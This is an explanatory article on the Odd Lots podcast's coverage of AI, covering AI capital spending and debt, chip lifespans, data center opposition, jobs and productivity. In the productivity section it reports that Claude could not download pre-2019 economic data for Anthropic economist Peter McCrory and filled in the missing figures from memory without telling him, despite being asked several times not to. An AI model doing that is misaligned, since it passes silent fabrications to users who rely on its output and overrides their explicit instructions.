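# How Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal cover AI on Odd Lots

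## What Odd Lots is and how it makes an episode about AI

Odd Lots is a podcast and newsletter about finance, markets and economics that Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway have hosted since 2015 at Bloomberg, the financial data and news company. Artificial intelligence has become one of its main subjects. The hosts are market journalists, and they mostly approach AI through long interviews with people who build, finance or use it. In these interviews, they ask three largely independent questions: whether investment in AI will earn a return, whether the tools are changing the wider economy, and whether the technology is dangerous.

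Both hosts have a background in financial blogging. Weisenthal was writing a business blog by 2004 and worked at Business Insider from 2008 to 2014, according to Hoffman's *Joe Weisenthal is not an AI doomer* (2026), a Semafor article and interview. Alloway covered capital markets for the Financial Times and was deputy editor of its markets blog, FT Alphaville. She once tried to buy a barrel of oil and has used mayonnaise prices to explain inflation, according to Bloomberg CityLab's profile *Tracy Alloway*. In 2026, new episodes came out on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays. They are free, but only Bloomberg.com subscribers get the newsletter. It went out every weekday in mid-2025, according to Odd Lots' notes from that time, and weekly by 2026.

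The best public figures on the audience come from Benjamin Wallace's August 2025 New York Times article, which Roush (2025) quotes in *The popularity of Bloomberg's "Odd Lots" podcast*. A Bloomberg spokesperson told Wallace that the show averaged 1.5 million downloads a month in the first half of 2025, and that downloads rose 52% from the first quarter to the second. That works out to roughly 1.2 million a month in the first quarter and 1.8 million in the second. The record, 2.5 million, came in April after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and had no obvious connection to AI. The hosts usually released two or three episodes a week but put out 23 that month, so the same listeners had about twice as much to download.

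A few terms recur in the AI episodes. Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, that build and run data centers at the greatest scale. Much of the new equipment is used to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People who speak of an AI bubble claim that investors have priced AI investments above what future earnings can justify, which can be true even if the technology works well.

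Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary use across the economy. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It must list the risks of the company's business, and it is useful to outsiders who want to know how an AI developer makes and spends money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, as Bloomberg's *Big Take* reported.

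### Where the method came from

Weisenthal said in the 2026 Semafor interview that when the show started, he and Alloway both had other jobs at Bloomberg and other outlets already covered the news thoroughly, so they looked for subjects that would never fit a news cycle. He recalled making about three episodes on the Florida real estate bubble of the 1920s, which he thought was useful to anyone trying to understand how markets swing.

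The pandemic changed what Odd Lots covered. Weisenthal argued that when something new happens, nobody is an expert and every journalist starts from zero. He and Alloway had begun their careers around the 2008 financial crisis and recognized the situation. They turned to supply chains, semiconductors, shipping and trucking, which were in the news but which few people had ever needed to understand. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they knew something about chips and were in the habit of asking what physically has to happen before a product reaches a customer.

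Social media shaped their choice of guests. Business media long relied on a regular roster of economists and bank analysts. Weisenthal told Hoffman that social media turned up people who could describe their own work, such as a trucker or someone on an oil rig, and that he often found them more interesting. He thinks such people are harder to find now because those with rare knowledge sell newsletters instead of posting for free. He still finds subjects on Twitter, now X. He said anyone who was not there in December 2025 would have missed the rise of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Odd Lots released an episode about it the following month. He also considers it good practice to talk to the Bloomberg reporter who covers a guest's field.

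Practitioners know things that economists don't, but they usually also have something to sell. The guest on an August 2026 trucking episode was the marketing chief of a company that helps drivers find parking. Guests on AI episodes include consultants who install AI systems and executives of the companies that develop them. These guests may be right, but their commercial interest gives listeners a reason to want to hear from a second guest.

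Weisenthal wants every episode to interest people who work at a fund or a bank, and never to feel beneath them. He also wants outsiders to be able to follow it if they give it some time. Some listeners have written to say that they started listening in high school and have since landed a first finance internship. The show serves both groups with explainer interviews, long conversations in which the hosts ask a specialist to explain, from the basics, how some part of the economy works.

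### The Claude Code episode

A good example is Odd Lots' *Why the Tech World Is Going Crazy for Claude Code* (2026), released on January 19. The guest was Noah Brier, co-founder of Alephic, a consultancy that helps large organizations adopt AI. He had used large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, since before ChatGPT, and had already explained his own setup in Every's *How to Use Claude Code as a Second Brain* (2025). The hosts started by asking why people were suddenly excited when AI models had been able to write code for years, and why shares in traditional software companies were falling.

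The Odd Lots episode begins with history, including a discussion of early coding tools in the first 15 minutes, according to a machine-generated summary with time stamps. GitHub Copilot, for example, worked like autocomplete, suggesting the rest of a line after a programmer began it.

About 16 minutes in, Brier explains what Claude Code adds. PPC Land's *Why developers are obsessed with Claude Code* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic gave the model two abilities. It can read and write files on the user's computer, and it can run Unix commands, the short typed instructions that programmers use to operate a machine. The first ability matters because a language model keeps no memory between conversations, so a chatbot has to receive the whole exchange again each time. A model that can write notes to a file can read them back the next day. The second matters because Unix commands can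 be combined to carry out long tasks. For example, a command that finds every file containing a customer's name can pass its results to one that counts them. Models handle these commands well because decades of documentation for them exist online.

From about the 28th minute, the conversation is about work. Brier had written only a few hundred lines of code himself in three months. Instead, he worked out a plan with the model, then ran as many as five sessions at once. Programming suits this arrangement because much of the checking is automatic, which isn't true of an essay or a business strategy. A program either builds or it doesn't, and other software can scan the code for likely errors.

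At about 42 minutes, the episode turns to markets, building on the earlier discussion. Most business software is now sold by subscription, which the industry calls software as a service, or SaaS. A vendor has to build one product for thousands of customers, so each customer pays for features it never uses and either changes how it works to fit the product or spends effort configuring it. Companies accepted this because writing their own software cost far more. If a tool like Claude Code makes it cheap to write a small program that does exactly what a company needs, some companies will write their own software instead of buying it.

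Brier sees a second threat, to products such as Salesforce that store customer records. Salespeople have to type what happened in a meeting into the right boxes, but a model can fill them in from a recording. "I think software is pretty screwed," he concludes. "A lot of it at least."

Investors pay for profits they expect years from now, so a software company's shares can drop while its customers are still renewing. In another Odd Lots episode, Jared Sleeper, a software investor at Avenir, said investors fear that many of these companies will eventually be worth nothing. In the meantime, he said, the companies earn little under standard accounting rules.

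Brier explains how customers could leave, but he gives no count of how many have. One of his own observations also weakens his argument. When he ran several AI sessions in parallel, he again faced the oldest difficulty in software, coordinating a large project, and a company that drops its vendor takes on that difficulty too.

The last part of the interview, from about 51 minutes, is about Anthropic's finances. Brier estimated that his $200-a-month subscription gave him $1,000 to $2,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. Weisenthal concluded that Anthropic loses money on a customer who uses the plan to its limit. According to the summary, the subsidy is meant to make programmers so used to Claude Code that they won't switch when a rival's model catches up. The episode opens with autocomplete, but companies and money take up roughly the last 17 of its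 59 minutes.

PPC Land credits only that one remark to a host. The hosts' division of labor is easier to see in an interview they recorded on June 17, 2026, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former Bloomberg reporter, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. In the edited text, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Alloway asks why a company trying to make money runs an economics lab. Weisenthal asks why life in June 2026 still feels so economically normal when the models are so capable. McCrory first points to diffusion, since businesses need time to adopt the tools and supply the information the tools need.

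The economy comes up within minutes here, far sooner than markets did with Brier. Both hosts also draw on finance when discussing regulation. Clark suggests that AI companies might verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and Alloway asks whether bank supervision is the right template. Weisenthal asks whether an outside firm should have to approve new AI models, as auditors sign off on company accounts.

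### How much of the show is about AI

The hosts open the June interview by defending how often they cover AI. Weisenthal says he doesn't know whether listeners like it, but a lot of the episodes are about AI, and it is "a pretty big topic." Alloway answers that AI is all their sources want to talk about, even those who work in markets or policy and have no direct tie to technology. Businesspeople at a dinner in Hong Kong talked about token consumption rather than the oil and jet-fuel crisis that was supposed to be hitting the city hard.

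This defense is reasonable but incomplete. It relies on what sources say over dinner, and journalists' sources are an unusual group. Weisenthal concedes that he can't speak for the listeners.

The schedule is more varied than the apology implies. Bloomberg lists four full episodes for August 7 to 14, 2026. Three cover tinned fish, trucking and El Niño, the Pacific warming pattern that disrupts weather and harvests. In the fourth, the chief executive of The New York Times Company discusses running a media business in the age of AI. In the last week of February, the hosts recorded a live episode on AI valuations, and Odd Lots released others on construction insurance in New York and the cook Alison Roman's tomato sauce. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Isabella Weber's Affordability Agenda* (2026) records that the guest on November 27 was an economist who wants caps on utility prices.

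A few weeks are too small a sample to estimate AI's share of the whole year or to rule out months when it dominated. They do show that AI has not replaced the older subjects, and it sometimes comes up in episodes about them. Bloomberg (2026) lists a 2026 episode whose title describes a "vibecoded" newsletter that makes the hay market more transparent. "Vibecoded" means that its author described the software to an AI model and let the model write it.

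### Telling the hosts' views from everything else

Listeners can easily credit the hosts with opinions they never gave. A stated view is something a host asserts in their own voice, not a question, a joke, an episode title or a guest's claim. Weisenthal's remark about the $200 plan counts, but it covers only one price at one company in January 2026. It was Brier who said software is "pretty screwed." On February 25 the hosts interviewed Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst who ran Business Insider, and he argued against the software doom scenario. Treating each guest's thesis as the show's position would wrongly suggest that the hosts reversed themselves within six weeks.

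Some remarks are harder to classify as opinions or questions. Weisenthal stated a view when he called the models' abilities "mind-blowing," then asked why the economy felt normal. When McCrory pointed to modest productivity gains, Weisenthal replied that this was no revolutionary shift, which could be his own judgment or a way to get McCrory to say more.

Transcripts also introduce errors. A machine transcript of Odd Lots' *Slack Founder Stewart Butterfield on AI* labels both hosts "Speaker 1," so the same speaker introduces himself as "Joe Wisenthal" and then as Tracy Alloway. Semafor's transcript attributes an interviewer's question about how Odd Lots chooses its subjects to Weisenthal, so he seems to praise his own editorial instinct and then reply to himself. Accounts of the Brier episode contain similar errors. The machine summary reduces his few hundred lines of code to "a few lines,"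 and his firm, Alephic, is misspelled "Alpehic" in the show's own notes and "Alphetic" in PPC Land. The PPC Land article also mixes the interview with its writer's own reporting. For example, it rates the database companies Databricks and Snowflake as safer than other software firms without making clear whether Brier said so.

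## AI as a story about spending, credit and scarce equipment

In November 2025, Alloway and Weisenthal interviewed Paul Kedrosky, a venture investor and writer who thinks AI is a bubble. Alloway opened with the idea that a company's AI capital spending may turn out to be its strength or its weakness, and that no one can tell yet which. Spending that no rival can match protects a company if paying customers arrive, but the company can't get the money back if they don't. She compared the situation with housing in 2008.

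Debt made housing so dangerous. When technology shares collapsed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses. In 2008, households had borrowed to buy houses, banks had bundled the loans, and funds had borrowed to buy the bundles, so falling house prices hurt the banks and funds as well as the households. Weisenthal said in the interview that technology had turned from a story about shares into one about debt. For years, the largest technology companies had paid for their equipment out of profits, but by late 2025 several of them and many of their suppliers were borrowing to build.

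### Kedrosky's case

Kedrosky argued that AI is a bubble that combines the ingredients of earlier ones: property, technology, loose credit and the hope of a government backstop.

A data center is partly a real estate investment. A developer finds land and a power connection, puts up a building and leases it out, and lenders value the building by its expected rent. One of Kedrosky's concerns was tenant turnover. An office landlord who loses a tenant can lease to anyone who needs office space, but the owner of an AI data center has only a few possible tenants, all in the same business and likely to cut back at the same time. A hyperscaler is almost certain to pay its rent, so it can bargain for a low one. A young AI company pays more but may depend on its next round of funding, and an owner who wants a higher return may still choose it.

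Investors have a reason to expect enormous profits from AI, but no long record to estimate them from. Some investors who paid too much for railways and internet companies were ruined even though the technologies worked.

The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns the data center and leases it to the technology company. The lenders' main claim is on the vehicle and the rent it collects. The technology company can then report a lease instead of a large loan, so anyone who looks only at its borrowing will underestimate what it has promised to pay.

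Much of the money is private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks, often with capital from insurers and pension funds. These loans rarely trade, so outsiders have no daily price in which to spot trouble. The fees on credit default swaps are a partial substitute. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee and receives compensation if a borrower defaults. At a fee of 1% a year, protection on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. A rise to 2% usually means that investors think default has become more likely. But a bank that has lent heavily to one company may buy swaps to reduce its exposure, which pushes up the fee without any bad news.

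The hoped-for backstop was not government policy. In the same month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then withdrew the suggestion. Lenders who expect a rescue accept terms they would otherwise refuse, so that expectation can enlarge a bubble even if no rescue comes.

Kedrosky's premises explain how a crash would spread better than they show that one is coming. Many construction booms combined property, new technology and easy credit, and paid off. Whether AI is a bubble depends on future earnings, and none of the four ingredients measures those. His claim about chips is more relevant, because it bears on how much the builders need to earn and how soon.

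### How long the chips last

Hardware makes up roughly 60% of the cost of a new AI data center, and it wears out long before the building does. Kedrosky said that chips used to train models run at full capacity day and night, and he estimated their useful life at about two years, perhaps only 18 months. He compared them to a used car, whose buyer should care whether the last owner raced it at Le Mans or drove it to church on Sundays, even if the mileage is the same. His argument is about heat damage, which is separate from the familiar complaint that better chips keep coming out. Alloway quoted it in a newsletter, *AI Can Cook the Entire Market Now*, after overheating at a Chicago-area data center halted trading at CME, the futures exchange, in late November.

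A chip's expected lifespan affects a company's reported profit because the company spreads the chip's price over the years it expects to use it, a practice accountants call depreciation. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips that bring in $3 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If it writes them off evenly over six years, the yearly charge is about $1.67 billion and it reports an annual profit of about $1.33 billion. Over two years, the charge rises to $5 billion a year and it reports an annual loss of $2 billion.

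The schedule doesn't change the company's cash flow, though. Whether the investment makes money depends on how long the chips actually keep earning. Over six years, the chips in this example bring in $18 billion, well above their price. If they fail after two years, they bring in $6 billion and the company has lost $4 billion. A company that had assumed six years would by then have reported about $2.67 billion in profit, and would still value the failed chips at about $6.67 billion. A lender that had given the company a five-year loan would still have three years of payments to collect.

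The best reply is that older chips can still run finished models for users, which engineers call inference, even though training a new frontier model takes the fastest chips available. An old chip is worth keeping as long as customers pay more for its output than it costs to power and maintain. Two years might then be a fair estimate of how long a chip is fast enough for frontier training, and six years of how long it makes money. Heavy use could still destroy many chips before they can be moved to inference, but Kedrosky's two-year figure is an estimate rather than a measured failure rate.

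This reply is weaker where electricity is scarce. A shortage of chips keeps old ones valuable, but if a data center can't get more power, its owner may scrap machines that still run because newer chips could do more work with the same electricity.

### What lenders rely on

Neil Tiwari of Magnetar Capital, an investment firm that finances AI infrastructure, gave a different answer on another podcast, in the No Priors episode *How Capital is Powering the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). He said that loans for chips are backed mainly by contracted payments from customers with strong credit ratings, such as Microsoft and Meta, and only secondarily by the chips themselves. If Microsoft must pay for five years, a lender with a five-year loan has little reason to care whether the chips are obsolete after three.

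Tiwari's firm has an interest in making these deals sound safe, but his reasoning holds for any loan backed by such a contract. The contract doesn't protect a lender whose loan outlasts it, or whose borrower rents to a company that may run out of money. Kedrosky's concern about tenants applies in both cases.

Odd Lots' *AI Can Tell Us Something About Credit Market Weakness* (December 2025) examined loan terms using data from Noetica, a company that uses AI to compare the terms of loans and mergers. Lenders were demanding more protection. Some wanted "J. Crew blockers," named after the clothing retailer, which stop a borrower from moving valuable assets such as trademarks out of its lenders' reach. Erroneous payment clauses, which set out who gets the money back when a bank sends it by mistake, were also becoming more common. Neither type of clause is specific to AI, so their spread suggests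 general anxiety in credit markets.

The same episode covered a data center deal between Meta and Blue Owl, an investment firm, in which debt made up 90% of the financing. That is exceptionally high even compared with leveraged buyouts, in which investors borrow most of the money to acquire a company. An unfinished data center also has no earnings, unlike most companies acquired in buyouts. With 90% debt, a 10% fall in the project's value wipes out the owners' stake, and any further fall threatens the lenders.

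Tiwari would presumably answer that Meta's promise to pay matters more than the value of the building. That is a good answer while the promise lasts, but ninety percent leverage is much harder to defend for the years after Meta could leave.

### The case that demand is real

A month before the Kedrosky interview, the hosts spoke to James van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, who had visited a data center site in Abilene, Texas. The site was one of five then planned for Stargate, a half-trillion-dollar building program for OpenAI. At the start of Odd Lots' *James Van Geelen on the Next Phase of the AI Buildout* (2025), the hosts joked about going through a data center part by part and creating a fund of the companies that make the parts.

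Van Geelen said the site needed 7,000 construction workers. The developers were also building their own power supply, ten gas turbines with a combined capacity of 350 megawatts, because they considered the Texas grid too risky after the blackouts of Winter Storm Uri in 2021. They used basic turbines because more advanced ones had a wait of several years. Demand for such equipment was good for old industrial companies such as Caterpillar, whose shares had risen sharply. Van Geelen thought the spending looked more like building a gas export terminal than ordinary technology investment.

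Van Geelen also gave the hosts a reason to doubt the comparison with the dot-com bubble. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and much of it sat unused for years as "dark fiber." He said AI companies were using new data centers at 100% capacity as soon as they opened.

Van Geelen still saw warning signs. Companies were borrowing against chips through special-purpose vehicles, which kept the debt off their balance sheets, as in past bubbles. Some people in the industry spoke about AI with religious zeal, calling it a "Machine God." Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was also helping to finance its own customers, including OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that buys AI chips and rents them out. He thought Nvidia had sound reasons for this, since it would benefit enormously if its customers soon built artificial general intelligence, or AI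 that can do most of what people can, and suffer badly if a market downturn stopped them from building.

Full data centers are good evidence against the dark-fiber comparison, but they don't show that the investment will be profitable, because chips can be busy serving customers who pay less than the service costs. Brier later estimated that his Claude subscription gave him tokens worth far more than he paid, which suggests that some chips were being used this way. Chip sales are also weaker evidence of what final users will pay when the chipmaker helps its customers buy the chips. Van Geelen's evidence therefore counts against the view that nobody wants AI, but not against Kedrosky's argument, which works even if everyone wants it at today's prices.

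### Coffee shops and electrical gear

AI spending can also do harm if it succeeds. Economists call it crowding out when one buyer takes so much of something scarce that others have to pay more or go without. They usually apply the term to governments, whose borrowing can raise interest rates for everyone else. In November 2025, Weisenthal gave WIRED an example involving physical goods, in which a company that wants to open drive-through coffee shops has to compete with data centers for electrical equipment.

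The example probably comes partly from Chris Hatch, a commercial real estate developer. He explained how coffee and fast-food chains choose sites for drive-throughs in Odd Lots' *How Businesses Decide Exactly Where to Set Up Shop*. He returned for Odd Lots' *Lots More on America's Electrical Components Crisis*, about projects stuck waiting for transformers and switchgear. A finished coffee shop can't open without this equipment. A transformer changes the voltage from the power line to one a building can use. Switchgear is the switches and breakers that control the current and cut it off when something goes wrong.

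Data center developers can offer far more than a coffee chain for quick delivery of a transformer, because the transformer is a tiny part of a multibillion-dollar budget and every month of delay leaves expensive chips idle. The chain's loss is easy to miss, because a shop that never opened doesn't appear in any company's accounts. That loss doesn't depend on whether AI turns out to be useful, so this worry is separate from Weisenthal's doubts about productivity.

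But AI didn't start the shortage, which dates from 2021 and 2022, when many goods were scarce. Most of that period came before ChatGPT. The other shortages eased while this one persisted, and data centers are a plausible reason. Weisenthal's example shows how crowding out works, but measuring how much of the shortage AI explains would require comparing order books and delivery times from before and after the boom.

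When AI companies sell large amounts of debt, investors can also demand higher returns from other borrowers, including the government and, in turn, people with mortgages. In August 2026, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, linked AI borrowing to yields on US government bonds, which were approaching levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. Its guest was Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, a large private lender, and its hosts asked whether people were exaggerating the risk. Inflation and government deficits also raise yields, so high yields alone don't show how much AI borrowing has raised them.

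### Doubts in Wisconsin and Michigan

Van Geelen had told the hosts that developers were choosing remote places such as Abilene partly to avoid political opposition. In August 2026, the hosts asked the independent writer Jasmine Sun why that opposition had grown so strong anyway. Sun had been reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan on residents and activists trying to stop data centers. According to the notes for Odd Lots' *What the AI Industry Got Wrong About the Public Backlash*, cities and states often used to design their tax codes to attract these projects, but had since made a "complete 180."

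Sun found that people far outside Wall Street, including electrical contractors and heating and cooling engineers, were asking whether AI was a bubble, according to Bloomberg's summary in AInauten's *Why Many Communities Are Skeptical of the AI Boom*. They have good reason to ask, because a data center takes years to build, and a contractor who hires and trains people for it needs the money to last that long. A town that gives up tax revenue or pays for new roads takes a similar risk. If the developer runs out of credit halfway through, the contractor and the town can't sell their stake the way a shareholder can.

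Opponents of data centers also question whether anyone needs them at all, Sun told the hosts, according to Bloomberg's summary in AInauten's *Why Data Center Pushback Is a Unique Form of NIMBYism* (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard"). People who fight a housing project or a solar farm often agree that society needs more of both, just somewhere else. Sun blamed the industry and policymakers for failing to make a convincing case for the buildout, which left people anxious about its use of resources.

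On that account, better cooling won't be enough to win people over. Van Geelen had said closed-loop liquid cooling, which reuses the same water, had largely solved the water problem. Even if he is right, someone who sees no purpose in a data center has no reason to accept its noise, power lines or effect on electricity prices. Sun's reporting helps explain what opponents think, but it covers only two states, so it can't show how common their views are nationally.

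Local opposition also matters to lenders, who assume when they finance a data center that it will open on time. It may not if a county board refuses a permit or a transformer is missing.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell heavily in early November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections (Nam and Ruwitch, *This was the week the AI trade cracked. So what's next?*, NPR, 2026). Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the election result would slow data center construction (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). By the end of August, Odd Lots guests had raised all of these worries except the one about the election. The Kedrosky, van Geelen and Sun interviews all predate the drop, so they can't show whether it changed either host's view.

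The fall doesn't settle whether AI is a bubble. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), a conversation recorded a week later, the economist Paul Krugman called himself "surprisingly uncertain" about the question. Alloway had said something similar a year earlier. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, said AI probably was a bubble, but also expected it to raise productivity significantly.

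Share prices are also a poor test of Kedrosky's argument, which is mainly about debt. Better evidence would be a data center owner that can't replace a departing tenant, a special-purpose vehicle that can't refinance its loans, or a steep fall in the rent for three-year-old chips.

The AI developers' stock listings should make some of this easier to see. Bloomberg Businessweek reported on Anthropic's confidential filing in 2026, soon after investors had valued the company at $965 billion, and said OpenAI was preparing to file too. These companies are among the customers whose payments are supposed to support the loans. Once they have to publish accounts, lenders and journalists can compare what the companies have promised to pay for computing with what they earn.

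## What the hosts doubt about AI's effects, and how they ask about its dangers

Published accounts can show whether AI companies are able to pay their bills, but not whether AI tools have changed how much other companies produce or whether the technology is dangerous. In June 2026, Weisenthal asked why AI had affected the economy so little and, about an hour later, said it was astonishing that the technology could devastate humanity. The two remarks are consistent because the first is about what AI has done so far and the second is about what it might do later.

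### Layoffs and the productivity figures

In a November 2025 WIRED interview, Weisenthal gave two reasons to doubt that AI was already transforming work. The first was that managers under pressure to show savings from AI may cut staff even if the tools haven't made anyone more productive. If so, a layoff is poor evidence of what the software can do. Better evidence would be that the remaining employees produced as much as the larger staff had, without longer hours or worse quality.

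His second reason was that the internet and the iPhone changed daily life but left little trace in productivity figures, which measure output per hour of work. That is fair for the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007, shortly before a long period of slow productivity growth, but it is less true of the internet. US output per hour grew roughly twice as fast from 1995 to 2004 as in the two decades before, and many economists give computers and networks much of the credit. Companies had been buying computers for years before growth picked up, so this history is a better reason to expect a delay in AI's effect than to expect no effect.

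### Three months of worry about jobs

By February 2026, a dominant fear among investors was that AI was so powerful it could make software companies worthless. A year earlier, everyone had called AI companies overvalued, according to the description of Odd Lots' *Henry Blodget on the Software Selloff Hysteria and the Problem for OpenAI*, which came out in March. Both could be true, since AI might ruin software companies without making money for its developers.

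Two days after recording that episode, the hosts spoke again to van Geelen, who had just published a scenario of an economic crisis in 2028. In the scenario he describes in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a transcript of the interview, companies replace office workers faster than the workers can find other jobs. Many of these workers have excellent credit scores, so lenders have never considered them likely to default. AI agents that shop for the lowest price also take business from payment and delivery companies. Unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls 40%.

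Van Geelen gave this a probability of 10% to 15% and said his own expectations were closer to those of his critics. Shares fell anyway after the piece came out, and banks and trading firms published rebuttals. He thought one of the better lines in Citadel Securities' rebuttal was that "recursive capability doesn't imply recursive adoption," meaning that software may improve itself faster than companies adopt it. He replied that nobody had to adopt spellcheck, because it arrived as a feature of word processors that people already had.

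The transcript has no speaker labels, so it is often unclear which host is talking. One host objected that comparison-shopping websites had existed almost since the start of the internet without destroying retailers' profits. Van Geelen answered that using such a site takes effort, while telling a phone to find the cheapest burrito takes almost none. A host also argued that if AI made some people fabulously rich and pushed prices down, the government could afford to support everyone else, much as it did during the pandemic. Van Geelen agreed, but wanted officials to work out in advance which data to watch and how to respond.

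The hosts didn't endorse the scenario. After van Geelen left, they treated the sell-off mainly as a sign of how nervous investors were. One said no one really knew anything, and the other called it "uncharted territory" for a technology to improve so fast and affect so many industries. They also complained that politicians in Washington were barely discussing the matter. Earlier, a host had said that progress might well level off and that office work involves more than tasks on a computer, but that the models were still improving very fast. Weisenthal's emphasis was different in November, when he was looking at what earlier technologies had done to the figures.

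Two more episodes that spring were about jobs. According to Odd Lots, a live one at the SXSW festival in Austin, with the pollster David Shor and the investor Byrne Hobart, covered whether AI seriously threatens the labor market and, as a separate question, what the government should do about it. According to the description of *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, discussed why the speed of AI development could make AI an exception to the usual view that new technologies destroy some jobs and eventually create others. Van Geelen had made a similar argument in February. He said the move from farming to other work had taken about 50 years, and he expected the AI transition to take five to 15.

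### What the viral chart measures

Much of the talk about speed relies on a chart by METR, a research nonprofit. In Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), two METR staff members explain how they make it. They pay skilled people to do software tasks, record how long each task takes, and give the same tasks to AI models. They then estimate the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result was 11 hours and 59 minutes.

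One host admitted to assuming that the model had worked alone for 12 hours. The figure actually means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Van Geelen had apparently made the same mistake in February, when he said that in two years agents had gone from two minutes of autonomy to between eight and 16 hours.

The host also objected that the chart looked less impressive at a success rate of 80%, which might still be too low for a business. Joel Becker of METR replied that the 80% figure was about a fifth as large but was growing just as fast, doubling roughly every four months. It would therefore reach the current 50% figure in about eight months. (A fivefold increase takes slightly more than two doublings, so nine months is closer.)

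Becker's reply deals with the pace of progress better than with the objection about business. If a model fails one time in five, someone has to check all its work, and Becker conceded that checking takes longer for a person who didn't do the work. He said benchmarks overestimate what companies will gain, partly because automatic scoring doesn't measure code quality and real projects involve other people and much larger programs. METR also had only about three people attempt each task, but Becker said different human completion times would shift the trend line up or down more than they would change its slope.

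After the guests had left, one host said there wasn't much difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of four. The other pointed out that the growth was exponential. Starting from 12 hours, task length would grow in two years to about 130 hours (three working weeks) at the slower pace and 768 hours (nineteen working weeks) at the faster one.

Neither number would show how well AI does a bank's work, because METR mostly tests software engineering. Weisenthal told Hoffman the following month that AI still wasn't as good with numbers and finance as many enthusiasts claimed. He was also calm about AI's effect on white-collar jobs, including his own.

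### Why GDP doesn't show it

In the June interview with Anthropic, the hosts raised these doubts with people who had a stake in answering them. Alloway said she had seen an estimate that the AI economy was growing by 2,000% or 3,000%, and asked why that wasn't showing up in GDP. Clark had already partly answered this by pointing out that the economy is very big. An industry that makes up 0.01% of the economy and grows by 2,000% still makes up only about 0.2%.

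McCrory answered that nobody can observe what productivity would have been without AI. The pandemic and changes in interest rates have made the figures unusually volatile, so growth could look ordinary today even if gains from AI were making up for weakness elsewhere. He had therefore tried to build an estimate from individual tasks, with his team looking at what people do with Claude and estimating how much time it saves on each one. Claude might take a few minutes to produce a research brief that would take a person several days, but it can save less time on reading a medical scan, which a specialist already does quickly.

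McCrory then added up the savings using a result called Hulten's theorem. In the simplest version, the gain for the whole economy roughly equals the sum of each task's saving multiplied by that task's share of total costs. If tasks that account for 2% of costs take half as long, the economy gains about 1%. His total was 1.8 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year for a decade, which he said would roughly double the recent rate. After ten years, an hour of work would produce almost 20% more than it otherwise would.

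The estimate assumes that today's models, used as people use them now, take ten years to spread through the economy. It would be too low if the models improve and too high if adoption takes longer. It also depends on how much time people still save after checking the results. When McCrory asked Claude to download economic data for his own work, it couldn't get the figures from before 2019. It filled them in from memory without telling him, even though he had asked it several times not to. An economist might notice the error, but a less expert user could fail to check and end up with a false result.

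McCrory called the evidence so far "suggestive." He said that labor productivity growth was modestly strong and that some of the strength might be in industries that use AI heavily, but his team hadn't published that finding. Total factor productivity, which measures output after accounting for both labor and equipment, suggested the opposite. That matters during a building boom, when output per hour can rise simply because companies have bought more equipment. His 1.8 points are a projection, so they don't contradict Weisenthal's observation that life in June 2026 still felt normal.

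When McCrory said AI often needs knowledge that exists only in employees' heads, Weisenthal suggested another reason adoption might be slow. He said star bankers might have reason to hoard what they know, since it could be the only thing keeping them employed. The hosts, he added, had recently asked David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, about this problem.

Clark's account of work inside Anthropic supports part of Weisenthal's skepticism. Engineers there were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. They had to stop and fix the system for adding code to the company's software after the extra code broke it. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of what a company gains.

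The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. McCrory said the labor market had gone through its largest slowdown on record outside a recession, and that young people were finding work somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Weisenthal's suspicion about layoffs doesn't explain slow hiring, although the same pressure to show savings could lead managers to leave jobs unfilled.

Weisenthal suggested that unusually heavy hiring in those same roles in 2021, rather than AI, could explain the slowdown. McCrory agreed and added that remote work might be the real cause. AI could still have made it worse, but hiring figures alone can't separate AI's effect from the end of the hiring boom.

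### Safety in the language of finance

METR's chart is popular with investors, but METR makes it as part of its work on AI safety. Alloway had found a Reddit thread in which someone responded to the chart by asking how to invest in OpenAI. She told METR's president, Chris Painter, that she hardly ever heard anyone mention the group's safety mission. He explained that when METR began, about four years earlier, the most convincing reason not to fear an AI takeover was that the systems couldn't do much, and METR wanted to know when that would stop being true.

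Weisenthal found it strange that the people most enthusiastic about AI were also warning about it. The only comparison he could think of was cigarettes, whose makers, he said, warn customers only because they lost a lawsuit. In fact, Congress first required the warnings in a 1965 law. Painter said many people in the industry sincerely believe the technology is dangerous and joined because they thought they could influence it by building it. He said the problem with this reasoning is that it always supports building more.

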